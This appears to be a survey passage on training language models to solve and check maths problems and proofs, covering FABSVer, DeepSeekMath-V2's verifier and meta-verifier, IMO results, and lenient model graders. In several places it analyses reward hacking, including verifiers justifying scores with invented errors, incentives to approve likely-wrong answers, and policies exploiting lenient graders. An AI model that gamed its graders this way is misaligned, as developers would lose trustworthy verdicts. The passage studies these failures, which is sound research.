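Training on verdicts stopped the self-checks from doing harm, but the gains over voting are small. The model solved six more of the 500 MATH problems and one more of the 30 AIME problems than voting did, and this comparison leaves out the compute used for the checks.

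For single attempts, alternating between periods of solving and judging worked best overall. It raised the 7B model's average from 38.9% to 40.3%, while combining both rewards in every step lowered it to 37.2%.

### A verdict in the same pass

Joint training takes more compute because the model has to write verdicts as well as solutions. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by having the model write its solution and verdict in a single response. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 with the right verdict and 0.5 with the wrong one. A wrong solution earns 0.25 if the model judges it wrong, and 0 otherwise. They report better solving and judging than earlier joint methods, with 51% to 71% of the training time.

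This removes the incentive to give a deliberately bad answer, but it also encourages the model to approve solutions that are probably wrong. If a solution has probability p of being correct, approving it earns an average reward of p, while rejecting it earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p). Approval therefore earns more whenever p is above one third. A model that maximized this reward would approve a solution with a 40% chance of being right, so a developer who wants stricter verdicts would need different rewards.

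*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also uses joint training, teaching one model to write a set of candidate answers and then merge them into a final answer. The reward for the set depends on whether at least one candidate is correct, which encourages variety. The reward for the final answer depends only on that answer.

### Proofs and the problem of invented errors

A program can't mark an ordinary written proof by comparing final answers, so training needs another trusted grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* builds one from expert marks:

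1. Mathematicians score model-written proofs 1 if they are complete, 0.5 if they have minor gaps, and 0 if they have fatal errors.
2. A verifier learns to list the problems in each proof and predict its score. If the prediction is s′ and the expert's score is s, the verifier earns 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. Mathematicians score the verifier's criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learns to judge whether the reported errors are real and justify the score.
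4. The verifier trains again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

Without the meta-verifier, a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the gain may be partly due to the verifier learning to get high ratings from it.

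The generator starts from the trained verifier and learns to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the assessment make up the other 24%. A wrong proof with an accurate, well-explained assessment can receive a reward of 0.24, while a wrong proof that the generator rates as perfect receives nothing. Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

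As the generator improves, its errors get harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. The system checks each new proof many times and uses the meta-verifier to confirm any reported errors. A proof gets a low score if enough checks find a confirmed error, and full marks if none do. In the last two rounds of training, these scores replaced human labels entirely, and quality checks showed they agreed well with expert judgement. But if every check misses an error, the verifier is trained on a flawed proof labelled as correct.

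### How results grow with compute

On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the trained model's proofs improved as the limit on revisions rose from zero to seven. The proofs it rated highest among 32 attempts scored well above the average, which is direct evidence that its ratings help select better proofs. However, the team's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had learned to judge as that verifier does.

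In a larger search, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, it revised each of the 64 best proofs eight times, once per criticism. This produced 512 new proofs and, at 64 checks each, required nearly 33,000 more checks. Human experts graded the results and found that, within 16 rounds, the model had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and 11 of the 12 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

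Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) followed much of this design in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* but dropped the reward for self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open NVIDIA model: the general release, one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, and one fine-tuned on examples of both proofs and checks.

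They also tested each version alone, using it as generator, verifier and reviser, on 30 development problems worth 210 points. Three models from other companies graded the results. All rows except the last count only proofs that the system's own verifier accepted.

| Search round | General release | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 47 | 70 | 91 |
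| 2 | 72 | 82 | 98 | 160 |
| 4 | 114 | 137 | 126 | 167 |
| 6 | 142 | 151 | 147 | 167 |
| 8 | 145 | 152 | 147 | 167 |
| 8, with the best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

Both trained versions started ahead of the general release, but after eight rounds it had nearly caught up on accepted proofs. Scores had almost stopped rising by then. Drawing more proofs from one version also helped little. Doubling the first-round attempts by the reinforcement-learning version from 128 to 256 raised the score of the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead used about as many tokens and raised the score to 159.

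Training also made the model a stricter checker. Moshkov and colleagues tested each version on 300 difficult proofs, accepting a proof only if it passed all eight checks. The general release accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs, compared with 12.4% for the reinforcement-learning version and 4.5% for the fine-tuned one. But the reinforcement-learning version rejected 64% of the correct proofs and the fine-tuned one 69%, compared with 23% for the general release. This trade-off suits a revision loop, but it doesn't show that the trained versions are better judges overall, especially since their own scores helped determine which proofs were in the test.

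A much smaller model can also benefit from this approach. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve problems, check solutions and repair its failed proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as a separate grader. The model scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench when it answered directly and 70.2% when it checked and revised its answers in a loop.

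### Tasks without a trusted grader

All of these methods need known answers, tests, expert marks or a grader there is reason to trust. Joint training would be most useful on tasks that lack these, such as giving advice or summarising a report, but only if what the model learned on mathematics or code carries over to them.

Some evidence suggests that checking skills learned in training transfer within a field. Chen and colleagues' models learned to check from their own solutions but also got better at judging another model's. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained mainly on olympiad-style problems and did well on an undergraduate competition. Li and colleagues claim broader transfer because their model had the best overall score among models of similar size on a set of research-style science problems. But the model's training included science, and the benchmark measures solving rather than checking.

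Other results suggest that the skill is narrower. Lu and colleagues found that training Qwen models to solve problems didn't reliably teach them to judge answers. Even a system trained for proofs can misjudge the hardest ones. At the 2026 IMO, Moshkov and colleagues' verifier and a separate jury of models both overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, to which the official graders gave one point each. In their development test, one of the 25 accepted proofs was worthless, yet it got full marks in all 24 checks by three versions of the system.

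Singh and colleagues trained and tested V1-PairRL only on programming, and Chen and colleagues worked only on mathematics and leave open whether their results extend to other fields. To test directly whether learning to judge mathematics or code helps with open-ended tasks, researchers could train a model to judge one of them, then have it choose among its own answers to an open-ended task. People would rate its choices against those of the same model trained without the reward for judging.

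Developers could instead use a language model as the grader for open-ended tasks, but a lenient grader can make training harmful. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on tasks where a program could calculate the exact true reward. In every replication, training on a lenient substitute led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. Model graders can be lenient even on proofs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2 averaged 73.8% on the advanced IMO-ProofBench problems across 64 automatic grades, 11.9 points above the score human experts gave it.
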